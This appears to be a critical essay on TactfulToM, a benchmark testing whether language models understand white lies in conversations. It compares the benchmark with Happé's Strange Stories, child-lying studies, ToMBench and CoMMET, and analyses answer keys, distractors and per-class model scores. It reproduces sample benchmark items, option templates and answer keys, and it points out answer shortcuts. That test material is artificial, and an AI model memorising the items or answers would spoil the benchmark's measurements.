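Happé's participants found the question "Was it true?" very easy. Of the 73 people she tested, 63 got all 24 stories right at the first attempt, and the other ten got 22 or 23. Most of their errors were disagreements about what "true" means. For example, some children did not think it was untrue to say that a girl with a cough had a frog in her throat.

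The explanations varied much more. The table gives the average number of correct explanations and the number of people who attributed an unsuitable mental state to a character in a white-lie story. Happé had sorted the autistic participants by how they did on separate theory of mind tasks.

| Group | People | Correct explanations out of 24 | People with such an error on white lies |
|---|---|---|---|
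| Adults | 10 | 23.7 | 0 |
| People with intellectual disabilities | 13 | 21.4 | 0 |
| Children aged 6 to 9 | 26 | 21.0 | 4 |
| Autistic, passed second-order tasks | 6 | 20.0 | 1 |
| Autistic, passed only first-order tasks | 6 | 12.8 | 5 |
| Autistic, passed neither | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |

Autistic participants mentioned mental states about as often as the children and the people with intellectual disabilities, but the states they mentioned were more often wrong for the story. One participant answered "having a joke" for 15 of the 24 stories, though this was right only for the stories about jokes. Others looked for a physical cause. One suggested that Helen was pleased with the encyclopedias because they were all about rabbits.

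*The Strange Stories Test*, a later replication with autistic adults, reports the same difficulty. The participants could give answers about mental states, but tended to explain the remark without considering the rest of the story.

### The questions in TactfulToM

Happé's narrator tells the reader what Helen wanted. TactfulToM has no narrator, so a model has to find the truth and the motive in what the characters say. In multiple choice, the justification question for Jamey's excuse has these options:

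- Jamey wants to decline politely without making Pearl feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant (correct).
- Jamey actually has to work this weekend.
- Jamey dislikes Pearl and doesn't want to spend time together.
- Jamey already has dinner plans with someone else.

Liu and colleagues write most of TactfulToM's wrong options by formula. Motives vary too much for this to work on the justification question, so they show a language model a few examples and have it write the wrong options. These must be mutually exclusive, consistent with the dialogue and plausible as alternative explanations.

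The distractors must be consistent with the conversation, which makes them harder to dismiss but can also make it hard to show that they are wrong. If "Jamey actually has to work" fits everything in the conversation, a reader can reject it only because another explanation seems more likely.

TactfulToM also lacks the variety of Strange Stories. Every conversation contains a white lie, and the comprehension question is always about that lie, so a program could get a perfect score on this question by always answering "no", without reading anything. The correct justification is always a considerate one, so a model that always chose the kindest option would do very well. The participant who kept saying "having a joke" got few answers right because only a few of Happé's stories were about jokes, but someone who kept saying "to spare someone's feelings" would do well on TactfulToM.

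Control items would help with this. In *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, White, Hill and colleagues adapted the test for children and matched the stories about mental states closely in difficulty to stories about other things, such as animals and nature. For TactfulToM, a good control would be a version of the restaurant conversation in which Jamey really does have to work, and says so beforehand while Pearl is away. A model that understood the original conversation would answer "no" for the original and "yes" for the control.

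### Both questions together

Even DeepSeek-V3, which did best, answered both questions correctly in fewer than half of the conversations. Liu and colleagues conclude that models may get one of the questions right by chance or by matching patterns, without connecting the two questions to understand the white lie.

With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V3 got 58% of the comprehension questions and 75% of the justification questions right. It got both right just under 50% of the time. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, that figure would be 44%, so the joint score is about what one would expect from the separate scores.

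The gap between models and humans is still large. People scored 92.11% on comprehension and 94.74% on justification, which fits three and two errors out of 38 answers each. With five errors in total, they got both answers right in at least 33 of 38 pairs, or 87%.

Models also score lower when the conversation contradicts the lie less openly. Judging by the totals, the percentages in the table are for models that reasoned step by step.

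| Falsifiability level | Comprehension, GPT-4o | Comprehension, DeepSeek-V3 | Justification, GPT-4o | Justification, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: contradicting truth | 79.41 | 79.41 | 55.88 | 88.24 |
| 2: ambiguous truth | 70.37 | 51.85 | 59.26 | 66.67 |
| 3: no truth | 60.87 | 34.78 | 43.48 | 65.22 |

Liu and colleagues take this to mean that models are good at spotting contradictions and poor at inferring a lie from its motive. DeepSeek-V3's comprehension score fell from 27 of 34 questions to 8 of 23, a drop too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's fell from 27 of 34 to 14 of 23, which could be due to chance. Part of the drop may also come from the different mix of stories at each level, since DeepSeek-V3 did worst on lies told to get out of a social obligation and level 3 may contain more of these.

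### Explaining the lie without options

When models had to explain the lie in their own words, their scores fell sharply. Depending on the grading method, DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 75% in multiple choice to 26–36%, and GPT-4o from 54% to 17–27%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the options inflate the multiple-choice scores and that models struggle to infer a kind intention unprompted.

The summary gives Llama-3.3 a multiple-choice score of 46%, but the model's results for the five classes add up to 61%. The 46% matches its comprehension score, so it was probably copied from the wrong column. If so, Llama-3.3's drop is larger than the summary suggests.

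The scores for lies of the "Santa is real" kind, however, raise doubts about the grading. In multiple choice, every model got all nine justification questions right, with or without step-by-step prompting. When they answered in their own words, none got more than four right by the similarity measure, and Llama-3.3 got none. The program probably often matched a reasonable answer to the wrong option, since a model that recognises why adults tell children about Santa should be able to say so. The same problem probably explains some of the drop in the other classes.

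OpenAI's o1 shows the opposite pattern on the comprehension question. For social-evasion lies, it got 31% right in multiple choice and 75% when answering in its own words. Alibaba's QwQ got 3% and 61%. If these reasoning models had taken the excuses as true, they should have answered wrongly in both formats. The gap adds to the suspicion that lost or unreadable replies lowered their multiple-choice scores.

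### Five classes, five different results

The overall scores combine results for different classes of lie, and the same model's results varied widely between classes. The table gives the multiple-choice percentages for two models that answered directly, along with the number of questions consistent with those percentages.

| Class | Questions | Comprehension, GPT-4o | Comprehension, DeepSeek-V3 | Justification, GPT-4o | Justification, DeepSeek-V3 |
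|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social evasion | 36 | 42 | 36 | 11 | 25 |
| Mistake hiding | 16 | 56 | 69 | 81 | 69 |
| Confidence enhancement | 16 | 44 | 44 | 88 | 94 |
| Emotional soothing | 7 | 86 | 86 | 0 | 100 |
| Imagination preservation | 9 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o answered 4 of 36 social-evasion justification questions correctly (11.11%). Guessing among four options would average nine correct answers, and would get four or fewer about 3% of the time. Five other models got between one and three right. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models tend to choose a particular kind of wrong option.

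The most likely wrong answer is the option that repeats the excuse, such as "Jamey actually has to work this weekend". A model that treats the excuse as true will choose this option and also answer that the statement was true, so it gets both questions wrong because of one misreading.

But this can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o. It correctly judged 15 of the 36 excuses to be false, so in at least 11 conversations it rejected the excuse and still missed the considerate motive. With step-by-step prompting, there were at least 17 such conversations. It may have chosen a less flattering motive, such as other dinner plans, or it may have contradicted itself, since the procedure doesn't require a model's answers to be consistent. Counting how often it chose each option would distinguish between these explanations.

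When a lie was meant to boost someone's confidence, models nearly always chose the right motive but often did not agree that the statement was false. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 15 of the 16 justification questions correctly but only one comprehension question.

The example that Liu and colleagues use to introduce the benchmark may explain why. In it, David agrees with Ben, while Lily is away, that she finds music theory a bit tricky, and later tells her that she is very talented at music. The answer key marks his compliment as false, but plenty of talented musicians struggle with theory, and David may well believe what he said. A model that answers "true" and adds that David wanted to encourage Lily shows at least as good an understanding of the conversation as the answer key reflects.

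Already knowing that Santa isn't real seems to help models a great deal. Qwen2.5 correctly answered all nine comprehension questions about imagination preservation but only 3 of the 36 about social evasion. Liu and colleagues also attribute these scores to general knowledge, and suggest that models likewise recognise symbolic accounts of death from common patterns in their training text.

The seven emotional soothing items probably have much the same correct answer and distractors, and so amount to one question repeated seven times. Their justification scores are all-or-nothing, whereas seven separate questions would almost certainly produce some mixed results.

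That repetition affects the comparison between models. When both answered directly, DeepSeek-V3 got 11 more justification questions right than GPT-4o across the whole benchmark, and seven of those came from this class. Without this class, DeepSeek-V3's lead is four questions out of 77.

### Was Jamey lying?

The restaurant conversation seems to be a level 3 item, since nobody in it says that Jamey is free at the weekend. Its answer key is open to challenge. Jamey's remarks about expensive restaurants give him a reason to avoid Pearl's suggestion, but he also says that Italian food is great, and Pearl never says what the new restaurant costs. Her only hint about the price is the phrase "speaking of five-star", which picks up on Jamey's own joke.

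The earlier conversation shows that Jamey has a reason to make an excuse, which makes it more likely that he is lying. But he could dislike expensive restaurants and still have to work at the weekend, so a careful reader could answer "I can't tell", and a trusting one could answer "yes".

Even the right answer to the justification question doesn't imply that Jamey lied. He could truly have to work and mention it to decline without hurting Pearl's feelings. DeepSeek-V3's answers at level 3 may reflect this. It chose the considerate motive in 15 of the 23 conversations but called the statement false in only 8, so in at least seven it accepted both that the speaker was being tactful and that the statement was true.

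The human score of 92.11% is the best argument for the answer key. It covers all three levels, but Liu and colleagues drew their 15 conversations evenly from them, so about five should have been at level 3, with 10 to 15 answers. Even if all three human errors were at level 3, people still answered "no" there at least 70% of the time. Most people evidently take an excuse like Jamey's to be a lie. In ordinary conversation, someone who complains about fancy restaurants and then claims to be busy when a friend suggests one will raise suspicions.

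However, the participants received the conversation with all its questions, including one whose options describe what Jamey believes when he "tells" Pearl the excuse, and another about who knows whether it was true. Anyone reading those questions would suspect a lie. Nine of the twelve participants were also annotators, and if they had already checked other conversations for authentic white lies, they knew to expect one.

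A fairer check would give people a level 3 conversation with only the comprehension question and let them answer "can't tell". If most still said that Jamey was lying, the answer key would be correct to mark the models wrong for answering that he was telling the truth. If many were unsure, the fall in scores from level 1 to level 3 would partly measure how much evidence the conversation provides.

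Happé avoided the problem by writing stories that were, in her words, "largely unambiguous". Since the narrator says that Helen did not want the encyclopedias, "Was it true?" can serve as a quick check before the harder question about her motive. At level 3 of TactfulToM, the reader has to guess the motive before having any reason to doubt the statement, so the comprehension question may be the harder of the two. DeepSeek-V3 scored 35% on comprehension and 65% on justification at that level, which fits this explanation.

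### First-order or second-order?

Liu and colleagues classify the comprehension and justification questions as first-order, and use "second-order" for their new questions about who can tell or detect a lie. But they also write that, according to Happé, answering both the comprehension and justification questions correctly indicates second-order theory of mind.

The two statements are compatible if the label describes what the question asks for and Happé's result concerns the ability needed to answer it well. "Why did Jamey say that?" asks directly only about Jamey's mind. But a full answer is that Jamey thinks Pearl would feel bad if Pearl knew what he thought of the restaurant, which is a thought about another person's thoughts and feelings.

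Happé's evidence for the connection is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. She did not propose the two questions as a test of second-order ability. She found that one in six of the autistic people who passed second-order tasks misexplained white lies, compared with five in six of those who passed only first-order tasks. The question "Was it true?" did not distinguish the groups, because almost everyone answered it correctly, including those who failed every theory of mind task.

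Happé ruled out the possibility that the stories mainly measured verbal ability, since the participants with intellectual disabilities gave good explanations despite an average verbal IQ of 57. But *What does the Strange Stories test measure?* (*Cognitive Development*, 2023) notes that recent analyses have cast doubt on the link between Strange Stories and related tests of advanced theory of mind.

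Even a firm link in people might not hold for language models. A person who explains Helen's reply correctly has probably thought about how her parents would feel. A model may have been trained on thousands of explanations of why people pretend to like presents, and could choose "so as not to hurt their feelings" because those words usually follow. It would then answer the justification question correctly without considering what Helen thought her parents would feel.

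### Other tests with "why" questions

Before TactfulToM, *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) included both of Happé's questions among its 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. "Is it true?" has two options and "Why?" has four. Understanding white lies is one of the 31 abilities it tests. Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote all the stories themselves, because models could have seen the original Strange Stories in training. Overall, the best GPT-4 model scored 75.3% when the results were grouped by task, compared with 85.4% for the graduate students who took the test.

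With only 20 questions about white lies, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The questions may also come from only about ten stories, since the Strange Stories part of the collection averages two questions per story. For most models, ToMBench shuffled the answer options five times and counted the most frequent answer. Doing the same in TactfulToM would show whether its stranger results, such as a score of zero, reflect the content of the options or only their order.

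More recent models still do poorly on some "why" questions. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and others on 591 stories, many of them illustrated, that unfold over several turns. The models answered in their own words and got credit for a story only if they answered all its questions correctly. They were nearly perfect on simple questions about emotions and desires but did much worse when they had to explain something.

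In one story, Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and calls out that he wants a blue robot. The shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises to Leo because the toy he asked for was out of stock. The question is why Leo is surprised to find the robot when he opens the bag.

Leo thought his mother had heard him, so he took her apology to mean that there were no robots left. Models most often answered that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind, which gives Leo information that only the reader has. With text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of these stories entirely right and GPT-5.4 got 48%. People got only 25%, although this seems to be two stories out of eight. Chen and colleagues think that participants overlooked details or overthought the questions.

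A similar error occurs in a picture-based example. Marie asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones, so he packs the medium one. Asked why he did this, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 suggested that the big one might be too large for a snack. This is a sensible reason to choose a medium cookie, but it is unrelated to what the father could see.

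CoMMET also tests the difference between a lie and a mistake. Leo takes a gold sticker from a teacher's desk and tells her that the wind may have blown it away. She repeats this to Mia, who was supposed to get the sticker as a prize. The teacher believes what she tells Mia, so it is false but not a lie. Asking only "Was it true?" would not distinguish her from Leo. In the broad category that includes such items, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly for about 69% of the stories, and Claude Opus 4.7 for about 90%.

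These models can answer some "why" questions well. In the stories closest to Happé's, a child says something like "Mmm, my favorite" in a happy or unhappy situation, and the model has to explain the remark and say how the child feels. GPT-5.4 got 95% of this category right. The situation shows whether the child is being sarcastic, much as Helen's disappointment explains her reply. Leo's surprise is harder to explain because the reader has to combine what he said with what he wrongly assumed his mother had heard.

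## Lie-ability questions

The lie-ability question in TactfulToM is meant to test whether a model understands that a speaker can try to deceive someone only if he believes the hearer doesn't know whatever would expose the lie. For example, Jamey can try to deceive Pearl about his weekend only if he thinks she doesn't already know that he is free. If he had just mentioned his empty weekend in front of her, he would need a different excuse. The model only reads about the lie, unlike in tests where the model itself lies.

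The answer depends on Jamey's belief, whether or not it is correct. If Pearl had overheard him from the hallway without his knowing, he could still try the excuse, but it would fail. If he wrongly thought she had overheard him, he probably wouldn't try it, although it would have worked.

### Children who peek

Psychologists have studied the connection between lying and beliefs mostly in children. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* describes the usual method. A researcher tells a child not to look at a hidden toy, then leaves the room or turns away, and afterwards asks "Did you peek?" A child who peeked can admit it or lie.

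In *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) used a version for older children. They asked 172 children aged 6 to 11 not to look at the answer to a trivia question while alone in a room. Half the children peeked, and most of those denied it.

It is easier for a child to deny peeking at an answer than to keep up the lie. A child who says "I didn't look" and then correctly answers an obscure question has revealed the lie. Psychologists call this semantic leakage, or letting slip information that an honest speaker could not have had. Talwar and colleagues found that children's ability to avoid such slips was related to their understanding of second-order beliefs. According to the summary in *Truthful but Misleading*, older children in this kind of trivia test peeked less than younger ones, but lying did not increase with age. Between the ages of 6 and 11, children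 seem to get better at keeping up a lie without becoming more likely to tell one.

Younger children already lie. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage model that Talwar and Lee proposed in 2008.

| Stage | Approximate age | What the child does | Related ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary lies | From 2 | Denies a misdeed, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone | None established |
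| Secondary lies | From 3 or 4 | Denies it and tries to look honest, but often gives the lie away later | First-order belief |
| Tertiary lies | From 6 to 8 | Fits the lie to the listener and keeps later answers consistent with it | Second-order belief |

In her doctoral dissertation, Klafka found that by the age of four, children adapt their lies to what the other person knows. The 3-year-olds she studied already lied for somebody else's benefit but struggled to talk about their lies.

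*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children* followed children for about eight months. They played a game in which they could keep stickers by pointing the experimenter to an empty cup. Children who understood that other people may not know what they themselves know were somewhat more likely to develop this kind of lying, but the result was only marginally significant. Understanding that other people want different things was a clearer predictor. A child who doesn't realise that the experimenter also wants the stickers has little reason to mislead the experimenter.

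The order of events also suggests that understanding beliefs helps children to lie. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (2024) found what its title states, but did not find that earlier lying predicts later understanding of false beliefs.

The connection between children's theory of mind and their lying is modest. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found an average correlation of 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in lying. The correlation varied with the order of belief tested and with the part of lying measured, such as telling a lie or maintaining it.

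### Telling a lie and keeping it up

These findings suggest that a child can tell a lie without second-order belief but needs it to keep the lie up. To deny peeking, a child has to think "She doesn't know that I looked", which attributes one mental state to the experimenter. To keep up the lie when asked the next question, the child has to think about what the experimenter will believe about the child's own knowledge: "If I give the right answer, she will realise that I know it from looking."

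Whether a child needs even a first-order belief to lie depends on what counts as a lie. A two-year-old who has peeked and says "no" may mean something like "I wish I hadn't", which isn't a lie if lying requires a deliberate attempt to deceive. The evidence linking second-order understanding to keeping up a lie is also inconclusive, because self-control improves over the same years.

Some lies require more reasoning about the other person's beliefs from the start. In *Children's second-order lying*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2018) had children play hide-and-seek against an opponent who knew the children were trying to deceive. Always lying doesn't work in this game, so a child sometimes has to tell the truth and hope the opponent takes it for a lie. Jamey can simply say something false because Pearl suspects nothing.

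The developmental results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' statement in TactfulToM that David can lie to Lily about her talent because "he holds the correct second order belief", since the two count mental states differently. David only has to recognize that Lily doesn't know something, which is one mental state, while a reader has to recognize that David believes she doesn't know it, which is two. A four-year-old might therefore be able to tell a lie like David's but not to answer a question about it.

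TactfulToM's question covers only the first telling of the lie. Pearl wishes Jamey luck with work, and nobody questions him further. But Pearl also says she will let Donyae know about the restaurant. In a level 1 version of the story, Donyae has heard that Jamey is free and could innocently tell Pearl. Jamey would have to foresee this to keep the lie going. A question closer to the one Talwar and colleagues studied would be what Jamey must avoid mentioning when Pearl asks him on Monday how his weekend was.

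### The template filled in

The lie-ability item is worded as an instruction rather than a question. The model must choose the correct answer from four statements, each giving a reason why the liar lied. The table shows these statements filled in for Jamey and Pearl, with Jamey's real reason shortened to the restaurant being too expensive for him.

| Jamey tells Pearl that he has to work because... | What choosing it would suggest about the model |
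|---|---|
| he believes that Pearl is unaware that the restaurant is too expensive for him (correct) | It has worked out what Pearl missed and that Jamey knows she missed it |
| he believes that Pearl believes the restaurant is too expensive for him | It has credited Pearl with remarks that Jamey made during her phone call |
| he is unaware that Pearl is unaware that the restaurant is too expensive for him | It knows that Pearl missed the remarks but has overlooked that Jamey saw her leave |
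| he is unaware that Pearl believes the restaurant is too expensive for him | It thinks that Pearl has found out and that Jamey hasn't noticed |

These are the four forms from the belief questions with "because" in front of them. Jamey's belief about Pearl makes the excuse possible, but his reason for making it is that he wants to decline without hurting her feelings, which is the answer to the justification question. If a model interprets "because" as introducing a motive, none of the four statements will fit.

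The template also uses the wrong piece of information. It inserts the real reason, that Jamey finds the restaurant expensive, but Pearl would see through the excuse if she knew he was free at the weekend. She could know that he finds the restaurant expensive and still believe that he has to work. The lie would then be less necessary, but it would not be exposed. Some items may use the fact that contradicts the lie, since the published percentages fit 189 lie-ability questions for 84 conversations, more than two for each. Others may be about an accomplice who joins in the lie. The published template includes neither variation.

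### The same answer every time

In the published template, the correct option always states that the liar believes the target is unaware of the real reason. A model could learn to pick the option that contains "believes that" followed by "is unaware that" without reading the conversation.

A model might not even need to learn the pattern. Someone who has never heard of Jamey or Pearl can see that people usually lie to those they think don't know the truth. Thinking that the other person already knows it would be a strange reason to lie, and being unaware that the other person is unaware would be an even stranger one. Only one distractor describes a familiar situation, in which the target has found out without the liar noticing.

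Writing more varied conversations would not easily solve this. Suppose Pearl overhears Jamey without his noticing. He still believes that she is unaware, so the usual option remains correct, but the option that says Pearl has found out is now true as well. If Jamey instead knows that she overheard him, he might still say he has to work, as a polite way to avoid discussing money. The option that says Pearl knows would then describe his belief correctly, but he would no longer be trying to deceive her about his reason. As long as the item is about hiding that reason, the answer follows from what hiding something means.

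A simple check would be to give the model only the four statements, in random order, without the conversation. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right, and with 189 questions, a score much above 31% would be unlikely to come from guessing. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test. A high score would mean that a right answer can't show that the model used the conversation, though it would not prove that models ignore the conversation when they have it. People should take the same test, because they could use the shortcut too.

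### From 100% to 32% under one template

Humans got 87.23% of the lie-ability questions right, which is consistent with 41 out of 47. GPT-4o got about 61% right overall. The table shows the results by class of lie for models without the step-by-step prompt. It also includes GPT-4o's score on the ordinary belief questions for comparison.

| Class | Lie-ability questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o, belief questions |
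|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake hiding | 27 | 100% | 59% | 81% | 64% |
| Imagination preservation | 28 | 82% | 75% | 100% | 68% |
| Social evasion | 78 | 60% | 51% | 73% | 62% |
| Emotional soothing | 18 | 39% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| Confidence enhancement | 38 | 32% | 21% | 58% | 57% |
| All | 189 | 61% | 50% | 75% | 62% |

GPT-4o got all 27 mistake-hiding questions right but only 12 of the 38 about confidence enhancement (31.58%), close to guessing. The gap is much too large to be chance, even after allowing for several questions coming from the same conversation. Six of the eight models did worst on confidence enhancement.

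These scores rule out the crudest shortcut, because a model that always picked the same logical form would have scored 100% in every class. The scores are also hard to explain by how well a model tracks who heard what, because in every class the target is absent when the real reason is given, and GPT-4o's belief scores stay between 56% and 68%.

The correct statement does sound different once somebody fills in the real reason. Suppose a person has lost a friend's present and says it is safe at home. "He says this because he believes his friend is unaware that he lost it" is a good explanation. The template works as intended here because the real reason includes the fact that would expose the lie.

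In another conversation, David tells Lily that she is very talented at music. Liu and colleagues don't publish the completed options for this conversation, but if the real reason were that Lily needs encouragement because she finds music theory hard, the correct statement would be that David praises her because he believes she is unaware of this. But Lily would surely know that she finds theory hard. The distractor, that David praises her because he believes she thinks she needs encouragement, better explains why people praise struggling students. A model with some sense of how people behave could choose it and be marked wrong.

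If this is right, models choose whichever statement makes the most sense as an explanation. That statement is the correct one when somebody hides a mistake, but often isn't when somebody gives a compliment. The run without the conversation would test this too. If GPT-4o still scored near 100% on mistake hiding and near 30% on confidence enhancement, the wording of the statements would account for most of the spread. If both scores fell to about 25%, the model must have been using the conversation.

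OpenAI's o1 got only 3 of the 38 confidence questions right, well below chance, but unreadable replies may again explain this score. OpenAI's o3-mini got 7 of the 27 mistake-hiding questions right, which doesn't fit the pattern at all. Liu and colleagues break down which wrong options models chose on belief questions, but not on lie-ability questions. A breakdown for lie-ability questions would show whether models preferred the distractor about Lily.

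The paper also does not report human scores by class. People made about six errors in 47 answers. If those answers were spread evenly over the classes, about nine concerned confidence enhancement. All six errors could have been among those nine, in which case people would have had the same trouble as the models.

Methods meant to improve reasoning had no consistent effect. The prompt "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's score from 61% to 54% and raised DeepSeek-V3's from 50% to 66%. The prefix that asks a model to put itself in a character's place lowered GPT-4o's score slightly, from 60.62% to 59.36%. The falsifiability level made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 51%, 63% and 47% at levels 1, 2 and 3, apparently with step-by-step prompting. One would expect this if the options mention only the real reason, since the levels concern only the truth.

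### Who could have told this lie?

The lie-ability template names the liar and has the model choose a reason, so the model can answer without determining whether anyone else could have lied. The question therefore doesn't test whether models can identify which characters meet the necessary conditions for telling a white lie, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way.

A question that matched the description would ask about one character at a time, as in "Was Marithza in a position to tell Pearl, as a white lie, that Jamey has to work this weekend?" The answer would be yes if the character knows that the statement is false, believes that Pearl doesn't know this, and knows the considerate reason for saying it. In a level 1 version of the restaurant story, Jamey mentions to Marithza and Donyae that he is free, and the answer key would be as follows.

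| Character | Knows that Jamey is free | Believes that Pearl doesn't know | Knows the considerate reason | Could tell the white lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marithza | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donyae | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pearl | No | Does not apply | No | No |

Donyae could knowingly tell Pearl something false, so she would count if the question were about lying in general. She doesn't count as someone who could tell the white lie because she never heard why Jamey would want to avoid the restaurant.

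In this version, the right answer would always be the liar and the accomplice, who are also the people who know the real reason. A model could still answer correctly by copying its answer to the information-accessibility question, without inferring what anyone believes about Pearl.

To prevent this, some conversations would need a character who knows everything but is wrong about what the target knows. Suppose Jamey steps out, and Marithza tells Donyae she is sure that Pearl was at the door and heard him say he was free, when Pearl was actually still on the phone. Marithza knows as much about the excuse as Jamey does, but she wouldn't expect Pearl to believe it, so only Jamey can tell the lie. A model that listed everyone who knew the real reason would wrongly include Marithza.

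## Lie-detectability questions

Liu and colleagues use the last of TactfulToM's question types to test whether a model can work out which characters have enough information to recognise the lie. In Jamey's case, the question amounts to "Who knows whether what Jamey told Pearl was true?"

The template is the comprehension question "Was what Jamey told Pearl true?", with the excuse filled in, followed by the instruction "List all the characters who know the precise correct answer to this question." This makes it an answerability question like those in FANToM, but about whether a statement was true rather than about something like the breed of Linda's dog.

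A model has to decide whether Jamey's statement was true, then work out who has the information to judge it. A mistake in the first step will probably lead to a mistake in the second. A model that treats his statement as true will list the characters who heard about his work: Jamey, Marithza and Pearl. That answer would be sensible if the excuse were true, since people usually know a friend's plans once he has told them. The list is wrong even though the model has correctly tracked who heard what.

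### Knowing that a statement is false

A person can know that a statement is false without recognising it as a lie. *The Ways We Lie* explains that lies differ from mistakes in what the speaker believes, and from jokes in what the speaker wants the listener to believe. The template covers neither of these. Suppose Pearl later tells Donyae, in a level 1 version of the story, that Jamey has to work. Donyae has heard that he is free, so she knows the statement is false. She belongs on the list whether she concludes that he lied, that Pearl misheard him, or that he mixed up his weekends.

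Liu and colleagues classify the question as second-order. But a model only has to decide whether Donyae knows that the excuse is false, which means attributing one mental state to her, as in an accessibility question. A second-order version would be "Who can tell that Jamey wanted Pearl to believe something he knew was false?" Donyae would then be a correct answer only if she had also worked out what Jamey knew and what he wanted Pearl to think.

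### Who qualifies at each level

Liu and colleagues give the template but not a completed answer for each falsifiability level. The answers have to come from the access table and depend on what counts as knowing.

In the published conversation, Jamey knows whether he has to work. Marithza has reason to doubt that he does, because she heard him complain about expensive restaurants just before he turned one down, but nobody has told her that he is free. Pearl has no reason to doubt it. The table applies these three states to the four roles.

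| Level | Liar | Accomplice | Observer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: contradicting truth | Knows | Knows | Knows | No reason for doubt |
| 2: ambiguous truth | Knows | Grounds for doubt | Weaker grounds for doubt | No reason for doubt |
| 3: no truth | Knows | Grounds for doubt | No basis for judging | No reason for doubt |

At level 1, the answer is clearly everyone but the target. At level 2, the observer has heard only that the liar is undecided about the evening, while the accomplice has also heard the motive. If "the precise correct answer" requires knowledge, only the liar qualifies at levels 2 and 3. But in the access table, the accomplice has access to everything the liar does, so the benchmark's answer at level 3 is presumably the liar and the accomplice.

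There is a good argument for including Marithza. She is present in all four parts of the conversation, so she has heard every line the reader has read. The benchmark's correct answer to the comprehension question is that Jamey's excuse was false. If a reader can know that, so can Marithza. If both can only suspect it, the comprehension question has no certain answer either. A model that answered "I can't tell" to the comprehension question and listed only Jamey here would be consistent, but the benchmark would mark both answers wrong.

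### The apple in the bed

In TactfulToM, a character can detect the lie only from something said elsewhere in the conversation. In ordinary life, liars also give themselves away. Yeter and colleagues recruited 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14 at science festivals and tested whether they notice this.

In their story, a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put something there, without saying what. Peter says he did not put anything in her bed, and Tom says he did not put an apple there. Tom's denial shows semantic leakage, because he mentions the apple before anyone has told him about it. He must have put it there, or at least seen who did.

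The researchers asked the children who had put the apple in the bed and why they thought so. They avoided asking who was lying, because young children do not fully understand the concept. Of the 128 children, 111 (87%) picked Tom, and 94 (73%) also explained his slip, for example by saying that the mother had not mentioned an apple. Some of the others had probably guessed. One reason for picking Tom was that his shirt was green, like the apple.

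Only one of the four 5-year-olds explained the slip, compared with 70% of 6-year-olds, 90% of 9-year-olds and every child aged 12 or over. In an earlier study by the same research group, adults caught about 90% of lies of this kind.

The children also heard a false-belief story. Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Marieke moves it to a toy box, not noticing that Kevin is watching through the window. Their mother later moves it again without Kevin or Marieke seeing. The first-order question is where Kevin will look for the chocolate, and the correct answer is the toy box. The second-order question is where Marieke thinks he will look, and the correct answer is the drawer. The children had to explain both answers.

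| Explanation in the chocolate story | Children | Also explained Tom's slip |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, correct | 107 | 79% |
| First-order, incorrect | 21 | 43% |
| Second-order, correct | 94 | 80% |
| Second-order, incorrect | 34 | 56% |

Children who gave either kind of explanation were more likely to catch Tom, but only the first-order explanation predicted this when Yeter and colleagues analysed the two together. After adjusting for age, children who had explained the first-order answer had about three times the odds of explaining the slip, though the plausible range runs from just above one to almost nine times. Yeter and colleagues conclude that children need first-order theory of mind to detect such lies, and that telling and detecting lies may draw on the same abilities.

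The connection is less certain than this suggests, because it depends largely on 21 children, and a child who is good at putting reasons into words would do well on both stories. When the researchers scored only the children's answers about Kevin and Marieke, not their explanations, neither order predicted detection on its own. They suggest that answering correctly was too easy for most children of this age to reveal a difference.

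The child in this experiment has to detect the lie, whereas a lie-detectability question is about what other people can detect. For the apple story, such a question could be "Who could tell from Tom's answer that he knew about the apple?" The mother could, but a father who came in just in time to hear Tom could not, because he would not know that the mother had left the apple out of her question. To answer this question, which is unlike any in TactfulToM, a model would have to keep track of who heard what and also infer what Tom should not have known.

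### Scores by level

People scored 90.65% on the lie-detectability lists, but like the other human list scores, this one probably gives credit for each character separately.

The table gives the models' scores by level, with the number of correct lists that fits each percentage.

| Level | Lists | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: contradicting truth | 34 | 8.82% (3) | 26.47% (9) |
| 2: ambiguous truth | 27 | 7.41% (2) | 18.52% (5) |
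| 3: no truth | 23 | 4.35% (1) | 39.13% (9) |

DeepSeek-V3 did best at level 3, which should be the hardest. Liu and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it mostly checked which characters had access to which information. They suggest that level 3 was less confusing because nobody states the truth there. They add that detecting a white lie requires understanding the kind intention behind it, not just noticing a contradiction, and that the model's reasoning doesn't reflect this.

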